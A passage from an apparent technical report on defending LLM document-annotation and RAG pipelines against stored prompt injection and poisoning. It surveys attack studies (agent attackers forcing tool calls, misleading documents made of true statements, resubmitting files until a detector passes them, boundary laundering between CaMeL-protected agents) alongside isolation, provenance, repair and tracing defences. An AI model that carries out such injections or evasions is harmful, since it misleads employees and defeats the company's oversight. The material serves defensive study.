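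Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested a stronger attacker. They built 100 scenarios in which a model uses software tools for a user, such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker could add text to the last tool's response, and tried to make the model call an unrelated tool with specified values, for example to record someone's blood pressure. An attempt counted as a success only if the tool's name was exactly right and the values matched almost perfectly.

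Sixteen AI agents worked on each scenario in eight teams. They saw the results of their attempts, shared notes and copied promising ideas from one another, with a combined limit of 320 attempts. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, these were the shares of scenarios in which every attempt failed:

| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | At the full limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
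| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The gap between Gemini 4 Argon and the other models in this table matters because companies may well use cheaper models for annotation. Attacks succeeded against several of the cheaper or openly available models in almost every scenario.

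The attacker's ability also mattered. When the weaker Gemini Flash models ran the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all of them for 150 attempts. If a company tests the same annotator today and again next year, the second result may therefore be worse because attackers have better models.

The scenarios involve tool calls instead of labels, but they are more relevant to annotation than many tests because Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless actions as the attacker's goals. In other benchmarks, a model might refuse to steal a password because the action is harmful, even if it fails to detect that the request came from an attacker. This can't protect an annotator, because a label such as "4" isn't visibly dangerous.

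Google had switched off the defences that normally surround its models. In a smaller test with those defences on, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each, and succeeded in six. This suggests that the full product is harder to attack, but the two tests used different scenarios, attackers and numbers of attempts, so they don't show how much the extra defences contributed.

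It is unclear how closely a supplier could copy these attacks. A private library might never show the supplier its reliability score, which would remove the feedback the agents used. The supplier could still practise on a copy of the pipeline, using the same public model and a framework's default prompt, and upload only the version that worked best. The attack would need to succeed only once, because the library stores the result.

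If an upload page tells suppliers that a detector has rejected their file, they can keep editing and resubmitting it until it passes. Companies can make this harder by sending a receipt that doesn't reveal the result, limiting repeated uploads and keeping a record of rejected versions. But an honest supplier might then wait days to learn that a false alarm had blocked its guide.

### False content that contains no instruction

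Even if these defences worked perfectly, they would not stop documents that contain false claims but no instructions, such as a guide with the wrong notice period.

*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to write such documents without knowing what anyone will ask. The attack starts with a genuine document, such as a medical guideline. A model generates questions that different kinds of reader might ask and works them into the text, so that searches are more likely to find it. It then revises the false claims to make them more persuasive. The attacker adds just one document and needs no access to the target system. The researchers tested raw documents rather than annotations.

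Fact-checking might catch this kind of document if the company has a trustworthy source to check it against. Fact-checking is less useful when every statement in the document is true. Suppose Calder's guide correctly says that Calder's reseller agreements require 90 days' notice. An employee asks how much notice the payroll team must give, and the answering model applies the reseller rule, although the payroll team's contract requires only 30.

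Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Facts, Wrong Rule*, call this rule-scope misapplication. They write the condition for using a rule *r* on a task *T* as

Applicable(r, T) ≡ σ(r) covers scope(T),

where σ(r) is the range of cases that the rule covers. For the reseller rule, σ(r) is the set of reseller agreements, and the payroll team's contract lies outside it.

One of their examples concerns Android's licences. Most Android software is under the Apache 2.0 licence, but changes to Android's Linux kernel come under GPLv2. The researchers added one document that correctly described GPLv2 as an exception limited to the kernel, and another that correctly explained the kernel's role in Android. When they asked which licence covered most Android software, the system wrongly answered GPLv2.

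The researchers built an automated system to write documents meant to mislead with true statements, and made 4,000 attempts against questions that three RAG systems had all answered correctly before the attack. The systems gave the attacker's answer 47% of the time, counting attempts that produced no usable documents as failures. Some finished sets of documents did not meet the researchers' own standard of true claims and clearly stated limits, and in a separate audit that counted only sets that met it, the rate was 36%. Plain false passages in the style of *PoisonedRAG* succeeded more often, at 67%, so the advantage of true statements is that they are harder to object to.

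Fan and colleagues then compared several checks at the time of answering, using the same documents for each:

| Check | Attacker's answer given | Correct answers to questions the rule does cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 85.1% |
| Screening each passage | 67.6% | 82.9% |
| Fact-checking | 65.1% | 81.6% |
| Checking that the answer fits the task | 31.2% | 79.5% |
| Applicability audit | 16.4% | 82.1% |

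Screening and fact-checking barely helped, as one would expect when the passages are true. Deleting the passages wouldn't be a good solution either, because people who ask about kernel changes need them.

The applicability audit uses two model calls. In the first, a model works out what the question requires, lists the rules in the retrieved passages and judges whether each one applies. In the second, it writes an answer using only the rules it judged applicable. The audit used about 2,100 extra tokens per question.

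For 76% of the answers that matched the attacker's target, the same model correctly judged that the rule didn't apply when the researchers asked it directly. Making the judgement was not enough by itself, because the error rate was still 53% when the second call didn't have to follow the verdicts. Attackers who designed their documents to defeat the audit also raised their success rate from 12% to 24% in a separate set of attempts.

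A company can't run this audit during ingestion, because whether a rule applies depends on a question nobody has asked yet. The annotator could still make the later check easier by recording which contracts, customers or dates a rule covers. Fan and colleagues found that stating a rule's limits more clearly, without changing any facts, reduced the rate of the attacker's answers from 70.8% to 22.6%. They edited the documents and didn't test annotations.

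Ordinary summaries may omit words that limit a claim. Shortening "reseller agreements require 90 days' notice" to "requires 90 days' notice" makes a true statement misleading, even if the supplier didn't intend to mislead anyone.

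## Isolating the annotator from the rest of the system

Filters, warnings and training are all meant to stop the supplier's guide from fooling the annotator, and all of them sometimes fail. A company can plan for this by assuming that the guide has fooled the annotator and limiting what the annotator can affect. An annotator that can only return a few labels for one document is far less useful to the supplier than one that can also search the contract archive or send email.

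### Why prompt injection needs different treatment from SQL injection

In 2023, NVIDIA advised developers to prevent stored prompt injection by cleaning user-submitted text, much as they would to prevent SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues that this comparison is dangerous. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare because developers can remove its cause. A company that expects prompt injection to be as fixable might buy one product and consider the problem solved.

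David C would instead treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Developers can usually fix such a program, but David C doubts that they can ever fully fix a language model. The article therefore recommends ordinary code that limits what the model can do. In the worst case, a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call.

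The article also endorses a rule from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Calder, the supplier, can upload a file to the library but can't read the company's other contracts, change another document's record or send messages from an employee's account. An annotator reading Calder's guide shouldn't be able to do those things either.

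NVIDIA's practical advice is sounder than its comparison. NVIDIA suggests limiting the length of entries, converting them to a fixed format, and restricting who can add to the database and what form their additions take. These measures limit the damage when an injection gets through.

### An annotator that can do very little

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the similar principle that once a model has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action, even through output that another model reads later. The company could apply this principle to the supplier library by adding one restriction at a time.

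The first step would be to give each document its own model call, containing only the developer's prompt and that document's text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a résumé that tells a screening model to ignore candidates who have worked for a particular company. If the model reads each résumé in a separate call, that instruction can't affect how it screens the others. Documents with several authors should be divided further. The GitHub discussions in Ask Astro had many authors, so an annotator should read each person's comments separately. Otherwise one commenter could influence the label on another's advice.

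The annotator also needs no tools, no memory of earlier documents, and no network connection except to the model. AWS advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted actor and to give the ingestion software only the permissions it needs. That software needs permission to read uploaded files and write records, but the model doesn't. Operators can also use AWS policies to restrict which accounts and networks can reach the database behind a knowledge base.

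Confidential material should stay out of the annotator's prompt, because even a model without tools can reveal whatever the developer gave it. But an annotator without the signed contract can't detect that the guide's 90-day notice period contradicts it, so the company would need a separate step for that comparison.

Ordinary code then checks the annotator's reply against a fixed schema. The score must be a whole number from 0 to 4, and the topic must exactly match an entry in the list. If a value fails the check, the code leaves the field blank instead of passing on the raw reply. The code should also log the failure. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed attempts can give early warning.

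The effective date has to be plausible as well as correctly formatted, since 1 January 2090 would be an implausible date for a guide now in force. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) presents a strict version of this check for models that take actions. In that version, a model's output stays untrusted until trusted code has put it in a standard form, validated it and released it for one named field. A date released as the guide's effective date couldn't then be reused as the date of a legal approval.

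The code writes the values to a staging record, which searches can't see. It takes the document's identifier from the upload system, because an annotator that supplied the identifier could overwrite the record for the signed contract. A second program later copies the values to the live record. This program might hold back any outside supplier's guide that scores 4 until an employee has read it. Without a rule like this, staging only delays the false score. AWS describes a similar separation for files, in which uploads arrive in one storage area, software converts them, and the knowledge base reads only from a second area.

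The live record should keep facts from the company's own systems apart from the annotator's guesses:

| Field | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader | Upload system | Calder's account |
| Upload time | Upload system | 3 March, 10:42 |
| Permitted readers | Document store | Procurement, legal, IT |
| Topic | Annotator | Contracts |
| Date stated in the document | Annotator | 1 January |
| Estimated reliability | Annotator | 4 |

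Names such as "estimated reliability" remind people where a value came from, but software needs a separate trust mark for each field. *Causality Laundering* (2026), a paper on tracking trust in the data that models use, warns that the benefit is lost if every field inherits one mark from the whole record. The company would then have to either distrust Calder's verified account name or trust the annotator's 4.

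### Who uploaded a document and who may read it

Suppose the guide's cover page reads "Prepared by the Legal Department. Cleared for all staff." An annotator that has to name the author and decide who may read the guide might reasonably repeat both claims, even though the upload system recorded that the file came from Calder's account. The company should therefore take a document's source and access rights from the system that received it, never from the annotator.

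*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) gives other examples of facts that a document's author can't easily forge, such as a sender's address that mail servers have authenticated or a timestamp that the system generates itself. Authentication doesn't make the content true, and a thief who has taken over Calder's account would pass the check.

Costa and colleagues also describe how to calculate access to text that comes from several documents. If R₁ and R₂ are the groups allowed to read two documents, and W₁ and W₂ are the people who could have written them, then for anything derived from both,

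readers = R₁ ∩ R₂ and possible writers = W₁ ∪ W₂.

If procurement, legal and IT can read the guide, and legal and finance can read the signed contract, only legal should see a summary that draws on both. The summary's list of possible writers would include both Calder and whoever wrote the contract. Under these rules, almost nobody would be allowed to read the summaries in a graph that merges hundreds of documents, though almost anyone could have influenced them.

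The sensitivity label that the annotator assigns needs a similar limit, because some companies use it to control access. A safe rule is to let the label restrict access but never grant it. A false "public" label on a confidential report would then have no effect, but a false "restricted" label could still hide a document from people who need it.

### How much a closed set can carry

Suppose the annotator returns a score with five values, a yes-or-no field and a topic from a list of twelve. It can produce

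5 × 2 × 12 = 120

different outputs. Choosing one of 120 conveys log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. The basic ASCII code uses seven bits for each character, so the whole record holds slightly less information than one character of text, far too little for a written instruction. The 60-word summary in the earlier example had an upper limit of nearly 600 bits.

If the annotator also chooses an effective date from a ten-year period (about 3,650 days), the number of possible outputs rises to 438,000. That is still only 18.7 bits, or less than three characters.

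The limit applies to each document. If Calder uploads 100 documents, their labels could together carry about 690 bits, enough for a sentence of nearly 100 characters. This matters only if something reads the labels in order and decodes them into text, which an ordinary filter doesn't do. A long list within one record could also carry a sentence, and so could a whole number of unlimited size, since anyone can encode a sentence as a very long number. A schema should therefore limit the length of every list and the range of every number.

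FIDES, a Microsoft system built by Costa and colleagues, includes this idea in its security rules. It ranks types of output by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no values lowest, then choices from a list, then free text. In one example, an assistant has to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The model that plans the assistant's actions receives only "yes" or "no", while the event's details stay in a variable it can't read. A policy could accept this because the email senders control only one bit of the planning model's input.

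The bit count measures how much of a message can get through, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the message can do. One wrong bit could expose a confidential file if the company uses a yes-or-no field to grant access. If each field has a single correct value, 119 of the 120 outputs that pass the schema check have at least one error.

### Typed outputs in three working systems

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested how much a system can still do under such limits. One model read the untrusted text and could pass only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from fixed lists to a second model, which could act. For each of three tasks, they compared this restricted version with an ordinary one:

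| Task | Values passed on | Success, ordinary | Success, restricted | Attacks, ordinary | Attacks, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two ratings per review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | Times from a fixed list | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | File and line numbers, categories | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction didn't reduce performance in shopping or scheduling, but the bug fixer lost about a third of its successes. Jacob and colleagues attribute this loss to the kind of task, because people explain bugs in ordinary language and the restricted version couldn't pass the explanation on. Labels and filters in the supplier library are more like the shopping task. But an answering model that received only the labels couldn't answer a question about what a clause means, because the information it needs, as with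 a bug report, is in the text.

The zeros don't show that the typed values were correct. The researchers' definition of prompt injection excludes false information, and they acknowledge that an attacker could still get misleading values passed to the second model. The shopping system also used the median rating across a product's reviews, so one corrupted rating would usually change little. The annotator lacks this protection because the guide has only one reliability score.

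### Combining labels from many documents

Employees will also ask questions that take more than one record to answer. For these, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend the map-reduce pattern, adapted from a method for processing large data sets. In the map step, a separate model call turns each document into a constrained value. The reduce step combines these values using ordinary code or a model that receives nothing else from the documents.

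One paper gives the example of an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model call for each file decides whether it is an invoice, and another model then writes and sends the email. A hostile file can get itself marked as an invoice, but it can't make the second model send other files to an outsider. The same pattern could count how many suppliers' guides mention automatic renewal, and one dishonest guide would change the count by at most one.

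Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the attacker could have achieved the same result by uploading a real invoice. This is less reassuring for a reliability score, because a false 4 gives Calder the benefit of that score without the reliable guide that the company wants and that an honest 4 requires.

### Summaries reopen the channel

If the annotator also writes a free-text summary, whole sentences from the supplier can again reach the answering model. The company could drop the summary field, but people use summaries to decide which documents to open, so it may prefer to limit what the summaries can contain.

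A template is the most restrictive option. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest one for comparing job candidates. A model that hasn't read any résumés writes a sentence with gaps for values such as years of experience, other models extract the values, and ordinary code fills the gaps. A developer could write a similar sentence for guides: "A guide to [topic] that states a notice period of [number] days and [does or does not] limit the supplier's liability." Calder might still get a false number into the sentence, but it couldn't add an instruction or a web address.

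The template also helps prevent omissions. An ordinary summary could leave out the liability cap without saying anything untrue, but with the template the annotator has to answer a direct question about the cap, and a reviewer can check the answer. However, a template covers only what the developer thought to ask.

The annotator could instead return the positions of a few important passages, which ordinary code would copy word for word. An employee would then see Calder's own words in quotation marks, so a request to use Calder's sales desk would no longer look like company procedure. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a similar design for a chatbot that answers questions about medicine leaflets. Every word it displays comes from the leaflet, but an attacker could still make it leave out a warning about who shouldn't take the medicine. Quoting is also particularly weak against stored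 prompt injection, because it can preserve the planted instruction exactly.

AWS recommends showing users the sources behind an answer, but warns that this doesn't prevent an attack and that checking complex material can take a lot of time.

Another precaution is to keep summaries away from any model that can send messages or open other files. LlamaIndex can hide the summary field from such a model, but that isn't enough if the model still receives the guide's original chunks. Under the Willison and Bista rule, an assistant that has read any part of the guide could answer a question about it but couldn't then send an email. An employee who wanted to forward the renewal terms to finance would have to do it themselves.

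A company that wants to keep such features could mark everything that comes from the guide, including the summary, as untrusted. *Causality Laundering* uses a cautious rule that gives a result the lowest trust level of any data it depends on, so a summary of ten trusted policies and one supplier's guide is untrusted. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* applies a similar rule to copied text, so an email pasted into a log keeps its mark when another model reads the log.

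Ordinary code has to read the mark and block the action, because a model can ignore a mark that is only a word in the prompt. Over time, the rule will also mark more of the library as untrusted. Somebody then has to decide when to restore trust. *Causality Laundering* treats doing this safely as an open problem, because the check can't rely on a language model.

The best arrangement for the supplier library is probably to give models a template summary and employees quoted passages, and to store the mark on both.

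### Acting on a document without reading it

Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023 for assistants that have to act on untrusted text. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never sees the untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the tools and stores the quarantined model's results in named variables, which the privileged model can use but can't read.

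Suppose an employee asks the assistant to email the guide's renewal terms to finance. The privileged model has the quarantined model extract the terms, receives a variable called TERMS, and instructs the software to send TERMS to finance. The privileged model never reads the guide, so an instruction in the guide can't make it choose a different recipient. But the instruction can still change what the quarantined model writes, which someone in finance will read.

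CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds controls on the data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tags the values it handles, and checks a policy before each tool call. A policy could, for example, prevent the system from sending contract details to an address that came from Calder's guide. *CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL by checking the plan before it runs.

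These designs suit annotation because the pipeline performs the same steps for every document. A developer can write those steps in advance as ordinary code, so annotation needs only the quarantined model. The privileged model matters for the assistant that employees use later, because that assistant's actions depend on their requests.

### When the mark disappears between models

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several protected assistants work together. They connected three GPT-5.2 assistants. One coordinated the work, one queried a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

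The database assistant and the coordinator both treated the database's contents as untrusted and kept to their plans. The coordinator had a quarantined model summarise the data, then put the summary into its written request to the messaging assistant. The messaging assistant treated everything in that request as its user's instructions, so it sent the data to both the colleague and the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one assistant to the next.

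The experiment also adds evidence that the earlier studies of summaries lacked, since a planted instruction got through a summarising step and a second model then obeyed it. This was a single demonstration with a set of applicant records, so it doesn't show how often an instruction in a long guide would get through.

Multi-CaMeL divides each request into a part that contains only trusted instructions and a part that holds untrusted data, which the receiving assistant's planning model can't read. In tests of five models on an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each assistant had its own CaMeL protection, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models.

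The constructed attack is stronger evidence for the protocol than the small improvement from 0.2% to 0.0%. Peters-Gill and colleagues also argue mathematically that in almost any group of such assistants, protecting each one individually can't guarantee the group's safety if one of them has a tool that returns untrusted data.

A knowledge base creates the same kind of boundary between the annotator and the answering model. If the database stores a summary without its mark, the software around the answering model can't identify the summary as coming from Calder.

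### What FIDES prevents and what it costs

FIDES gives each piece of data one label for trust and another for who may read it. It hides untrusted data in variables and checks the labels before each tool call. *SPA* (2026), which extends this approach to assistants that work across many requests, traces the two labels to older rules in computer security, known as information-flow control. Under these rules, secret information shouldn't flow to people without permission to see it, and untrusted information shouldn't influence actions that require trusted input.

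Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with GPT-4o as the model. Without any protection, an ordinary assistant carried out 152 of the planted attacks. With the label checks switched on, by the researchers' own count, none succeeded. The checks also prevented some legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Ordinary assistant, no checks | Ordinary assistant, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
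|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary assistant under the same checks, but a company that has no checks today would see its average completion rate fall from about 84% to 50%. Some of this loss was deliberate, because many banking tasks required the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, and newer models would probably reduce the loss further.

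This drawback would mostly affect the answering model, since the annotator doesn't choose any actions. The count of zero successful attacks is also less relevant to annotation than it seems. The researchers inspected the attacks that AgentDojo recorded as successful and discounted some, including those that changed the wording of a result without changing the assistant's actions or leaking data. Those attacks would matter for an annotator, because its wording is what an attacker would try to change. In one of the researchers' examples, an email could still make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

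The researchers also marked as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks used, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where an attack will appear. The tested version didn't include typed outputs either, so the benchmark provides no evidence about the yes-or-no limit.

### Gaps that remain in the newer designs

A system can also leak information through actions it doesn't take. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) shows that CaMeL's tags miss some of these leaks. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a confidential file mentions a merger. If the file doesn't mention one, the change never happens, and CaMeL doesn't tag the "no", even though it reveals that the file doesn't mention a merger. One such bit may not matter, but a program that ran many such checks could reveal much more. FIDES has a related gap, because someone who can see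 which tools it calls may be able to infer part of what it read.

*PerMIT* (2026), which presents a system for protecting the long-term memory of AI assistants, acknowledges that isolation limits hidden influence but doesn't establish that information approved by a person or a checking program is harmless. Approvals also last indefinitely by default, and the system doesn't check whether separately approved values make sense together.

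In the supplier library, an employee might approve "Master Agreement" as the guide's topic because the guide explains that agreement. The employee might then approve the new date on its cover. Both values are accurate, but a search for the newest document on the Master Agreement would return Calder's guide, with its 90-day notice period, ahead of the signed contract.

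## Tracing and repairing corrupted annotations

Suppose an employee notices that Calder's guide gives the wrong notice period and deletes the file. The next search can still return 90 days, because the system still holds the guide's summary, its embedding and the graph relation that links the Master Agreement to the false period. The system may also have cached an answer, and someone in payroll may have copied it into a planning note.

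Most research on this problem concerns AI assistants that save notes for later conversations, so it is closely related but indirect evidence about document libraries. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of these assistants' memories, describes deletion as a cascade through logs, summaries, embeddings and caches. It cites work in which supposedly forgotten information came back when someone asked for it indirectly or under another name. A common cause, tested by *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), is that deleting a source record leaves any earlier summary of it untouched. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts a deletion as correct only if it removes a message and everything the model derived from it.

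### What to record with each annotation

To delete or repair everything derived from the guide, the company has to know what came from it. The ingestion software can save a provenance record with each annotation:

| Field | Use in a repair |
|---|---|
| Hash of the source file | Finds everything made from that exact file |
| Uploader and upload time | Finds the supplier's other files |
| Extractor and version | Finds other files with the same extraction fault |
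| Model, prompt and label definitions, with versions | Finds annotations to redo when one of these changes |
| Time of writing | Narrows down which answers to recheck |
| Parent records | Links the annotation to everything the model read to write it |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so the record also needs a document number that stays the same across versions. Otherwise, if Calder replaced a hostile guide with a clean one, a search for the new file's hash would miss annotations made from the old file.

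Developers may forget to record which version of the label definitions the model used. If the company decides that a reliability score of 3 requires an independent audit, the old 3s are out of date, even though no document has changed. *MemShift* (2026), which studies assistants' memories, found that three existing memory formats recorded where information came from but not which definitions the model had used.

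The list of parents has to include everything in the annotator's prompt. If the pipeline shows the annotator its own summary of the previous chunk, that summary is also a parent.

### Finding everything derived from the guide

For Calder's guide, part of the record might look like this:

| Record | Parents |
|---|---|
| Extracted text | Calder's file |
| Chunk 7, on notice | Extracted text |
| Chunk 8, on renewals | Extracted text |
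| Summary of chunk 7 | Chunk 7 |
| Summary of chunk 8 | Chunk 8, summary of chunk 7 |
| Relation: Master Agreement → 90 days | Chunk 7 |
| Description of the Master Agreement | That relation, the signed contract |
| Cached answer about payroll's notice period | Description of the Master Agreement |

The software starts with the file and finds every record that lists it as a parent. It then finds the records that list any of those as parents, and repeats this step until it finds no new records. In this example, it reaches the cached answer in the fifth round, even if the answer never mentions Calder's guide.

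Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, write the result of this search as

C(F) = Reach(F; E),

where *F* is the set of records that the company no longer trusts, *E* is the set of links from each record to those made from it, and C(F) contains *F* and everything the links lead to.

The search can list outputs that the bad text didn't affect, because an output's parents include everything the model read to produce it. For example, the summary of chunk 8 is on the list even if the false notice period never influenced it. In a graph that merges hundreds of documents, one bad file could put a large share of the merged descriptions on the list.

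It can also miss copies that people make. If someone uploads the payroll planning note to the library, it arrives as an internal document with its own hash, a trusted uploader, and no link back to Calder. The company could search for text that mentions 90 days, but might miss a reworded copy.

*Always-On Agents* warns that systems which merge records by summarising them may already have destroyed the links needed for repairs. The graph descriptions in He's thesis had no such links. A company without these links may have to rebuild all its merged records from the original files.

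### Repairing the records

The company should hide the guide and everything on the list from search before it starts rebuilding. It can keep copies for its investigation where the answering model can't reach them. Employees will temporarily get fewer results, but the signed contract's own chunks will remain available.

Zhao and colleagues tested six existing memory systems without this step. After someone deleted or corrected a source, or a software tool changed, the systems left between 70% and 94% of the affected records in use. Hiding every affected record reduced the figure to zero, but that result follows from the test's design, which assumed a complete list of parents.

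The repair depends on the fault. If the company no longer wants the guide, it can delete the guide's chunks, summaries and labels. If it wants to keep the guide but the extractor included a hidden certification claim, it has to extract the text again by a different method, because the same extractor would return the same claim.

The annotator then writes new annotations from the new text, without its old summaries as input. Developers have to bypass any cache that would return the earlier output, embed the chunks again, and update the keyword index. If the old summary called the liability terms "approved", an embedding made from it could still match searches for approved terms after someone corrected the summary.

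The software next repairs the merged records in order. It rebuilds the description of the Master Agreement from the signed contract, then any group summary that uses the description, and then the cached answers. Zhao and colleagues return a record to use only after it and any repaired records it depends on have each passed a check. For the Master Agreement, the check could compare the notice period in the new description with the one in the contract.

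Some records can't be rebuilt, especially after a deletion, which leaves many without the input they need. A correction supplies a replacement for the bad source. In one of the two benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used, attempting every possible repair restored 25% of the candidate records after a deletion and 49% after a correction. In the other, it restored 5.5% and 36%. Their method, which weighs the value of each repair against its cost, achieved over 90% of these repairs for 57% to 76% of the cost.

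Finally, the company has to recheck answers that employees received before the repair. This requires a log of each question, the records that the answering model read, any filters and the answer. Software can repeat the questions whose answers relied on a withdrawn record and alert employees if the answers have changed. If payroll has already planned around a 90-day notice period, someone has to tell them so that they can revise the plan.

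The log's list of records that were read won't include documents that were wrongly hidden. Suppose a false reliability score of 1 kept a breach report out of the results. To find the searches that missed the report, the software has to repeat every search that used a reliability filter while the false score was in place.

### Tracing a bad answer to a stored text

A company may not know which file is bad and may have only an employee's complaint about an answer. Several research systems start from such a complaint.

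*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which the researchers describe as the first system of this kind. It retrieves the five texts closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to produce the reported wrong answer. It removes those the model flags and retrieves more until it has five that the model considers harmless. It then asks the question again. If the wrong answer persists, the researchers conclude that an attack didn't cause it.

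RAGForensics classified at least 97% of texts correctly in tests on three collections. Its accuracy stayed above 96% when attackers who knew how it worked added either the correct answer or a claim that the text would lead to the correct answer.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by several of the same researchers, reports that RAGForensics missed between 61% and 80% of planted texts in one collection when the texts were designed to make the answering model refuse to answer. The researchers think instructions in the texts misled the model judging them.

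Their new system, RAGOrigin, doesn't ask a model for a verdict on each text. It first takes the ranked texts five at a time and generates an answer from each group, stopping once half the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. It then gives every text in those groups three scores:

- how close its embedding is to the question's
- how well a model can predict the question after reading the text
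- how well a model can predict the wrong answer after reading the text and the question

RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, averages them and divides the texts into two clusters. It treats the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned. In the main tests, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless texts and missed at most 1% of planted ones. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees. Adding harmless text, text about another question, or specially optimised strings barely reduced its accuracy. But because it always makes two clusters, it will usually flag some texts even when none have been planted, so a company shouldn't let it delete texts automatically.

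### AttnTrace and split instructions

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token when processing a later one. For each text *T* and output *Y*, AttnTrace calculates

score(T) = the average of a(t, Y) over the five highest-scoring tokens *t* in *T*,

where a(t, Y) is the average attention from the output to token *t*. Using only five tokens excludes many weights that are mostly noise.

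Several planted texts can also split the attention, which makes each one look less important. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation 30 times, each time with a random 40% of the texts, and averages the results.

Wang and colleagues compared the three systems on planted false passages, and on instructions split into four fragments that work only together:

| System | False passages found | Split fragments found | Time to trace false passages |
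|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 90–99% | 1–13% | about 170 seconds |
| RAGOrigin | 97–99% | 28–37% | about 4 seconds |
| AttnTrace | 89–96% | 77–87% | 6–9 seconds |

RAGOrigin was faster and slightly more accurate on ordinary false passages. It did badly on instructions split across several texts because it scores each text separately, and no single fragment explains the output. But the answering models resisted these split attacks until the researchers removed the user's request, so a company may rarely face them in this form.

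The researchers also tried to optimise hostile text to control the answer while drawing little of the model's attention. In a test with 50 questions, the attacks still succeeded at least 94% of the time, but AttnTrace ranked the planted text first in every successful attack.

Companies can't see the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5, so Wang and colleagues used a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to trace those models' outputs. It still found at least 87% of the planted texts. AttnTrace normally returns five texts, however many were planted. If Calder planted three, at least two of the five would be false alarms.

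### From the stored text to the source file

All these systems trace an answer only as far as a text in the knowledge base or in the answering model's prompt. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) narrows the result to particular characters, but only within a retrieved text. If the answer about 90 days came from the graph's description of the Master Agreement, a trace could identify that description, which the company's own model wrote. Deleting the description wouldn't remove the guide, and the false period could return the next time the software rebuilt the graph.

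The provenance record shows that the description's parents are the signed contract and Calder's guide. The company could then run AttnTrace again, with the parents as the input and the description as the output, to see which passage most influenced the description.

In a similar example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrote a favourable review of an 18,350-word paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. In 36 seconds, AttnTrace ranked the 100-word passage containing the instruction first. This is only one paper, and a long review gives the method more output to analyse than a reliability score of 4 does.

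A simpler way to test a score is to remove the suspect passage, annotate the guide again and see whether the score is still 4. The company should remove all suspect passages together, because Calder may have repeated the instruction. When Wang and colleagues planted an instruction five times, a method that removed one text at a time found only 13% to 18% of the hostile texts.

Tran and colleagues write that tracing methods still mostly diagnose attacks, and that connecting them to automatic repair remains future work. They also warn that tracing can become less accurate when an attacker paraphrases the planted text. An annotator's summary is usually a paraphrase, so the same problem could arise even if the attacker doesn't reword anything.

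### Why agreement between two models is weak evidence

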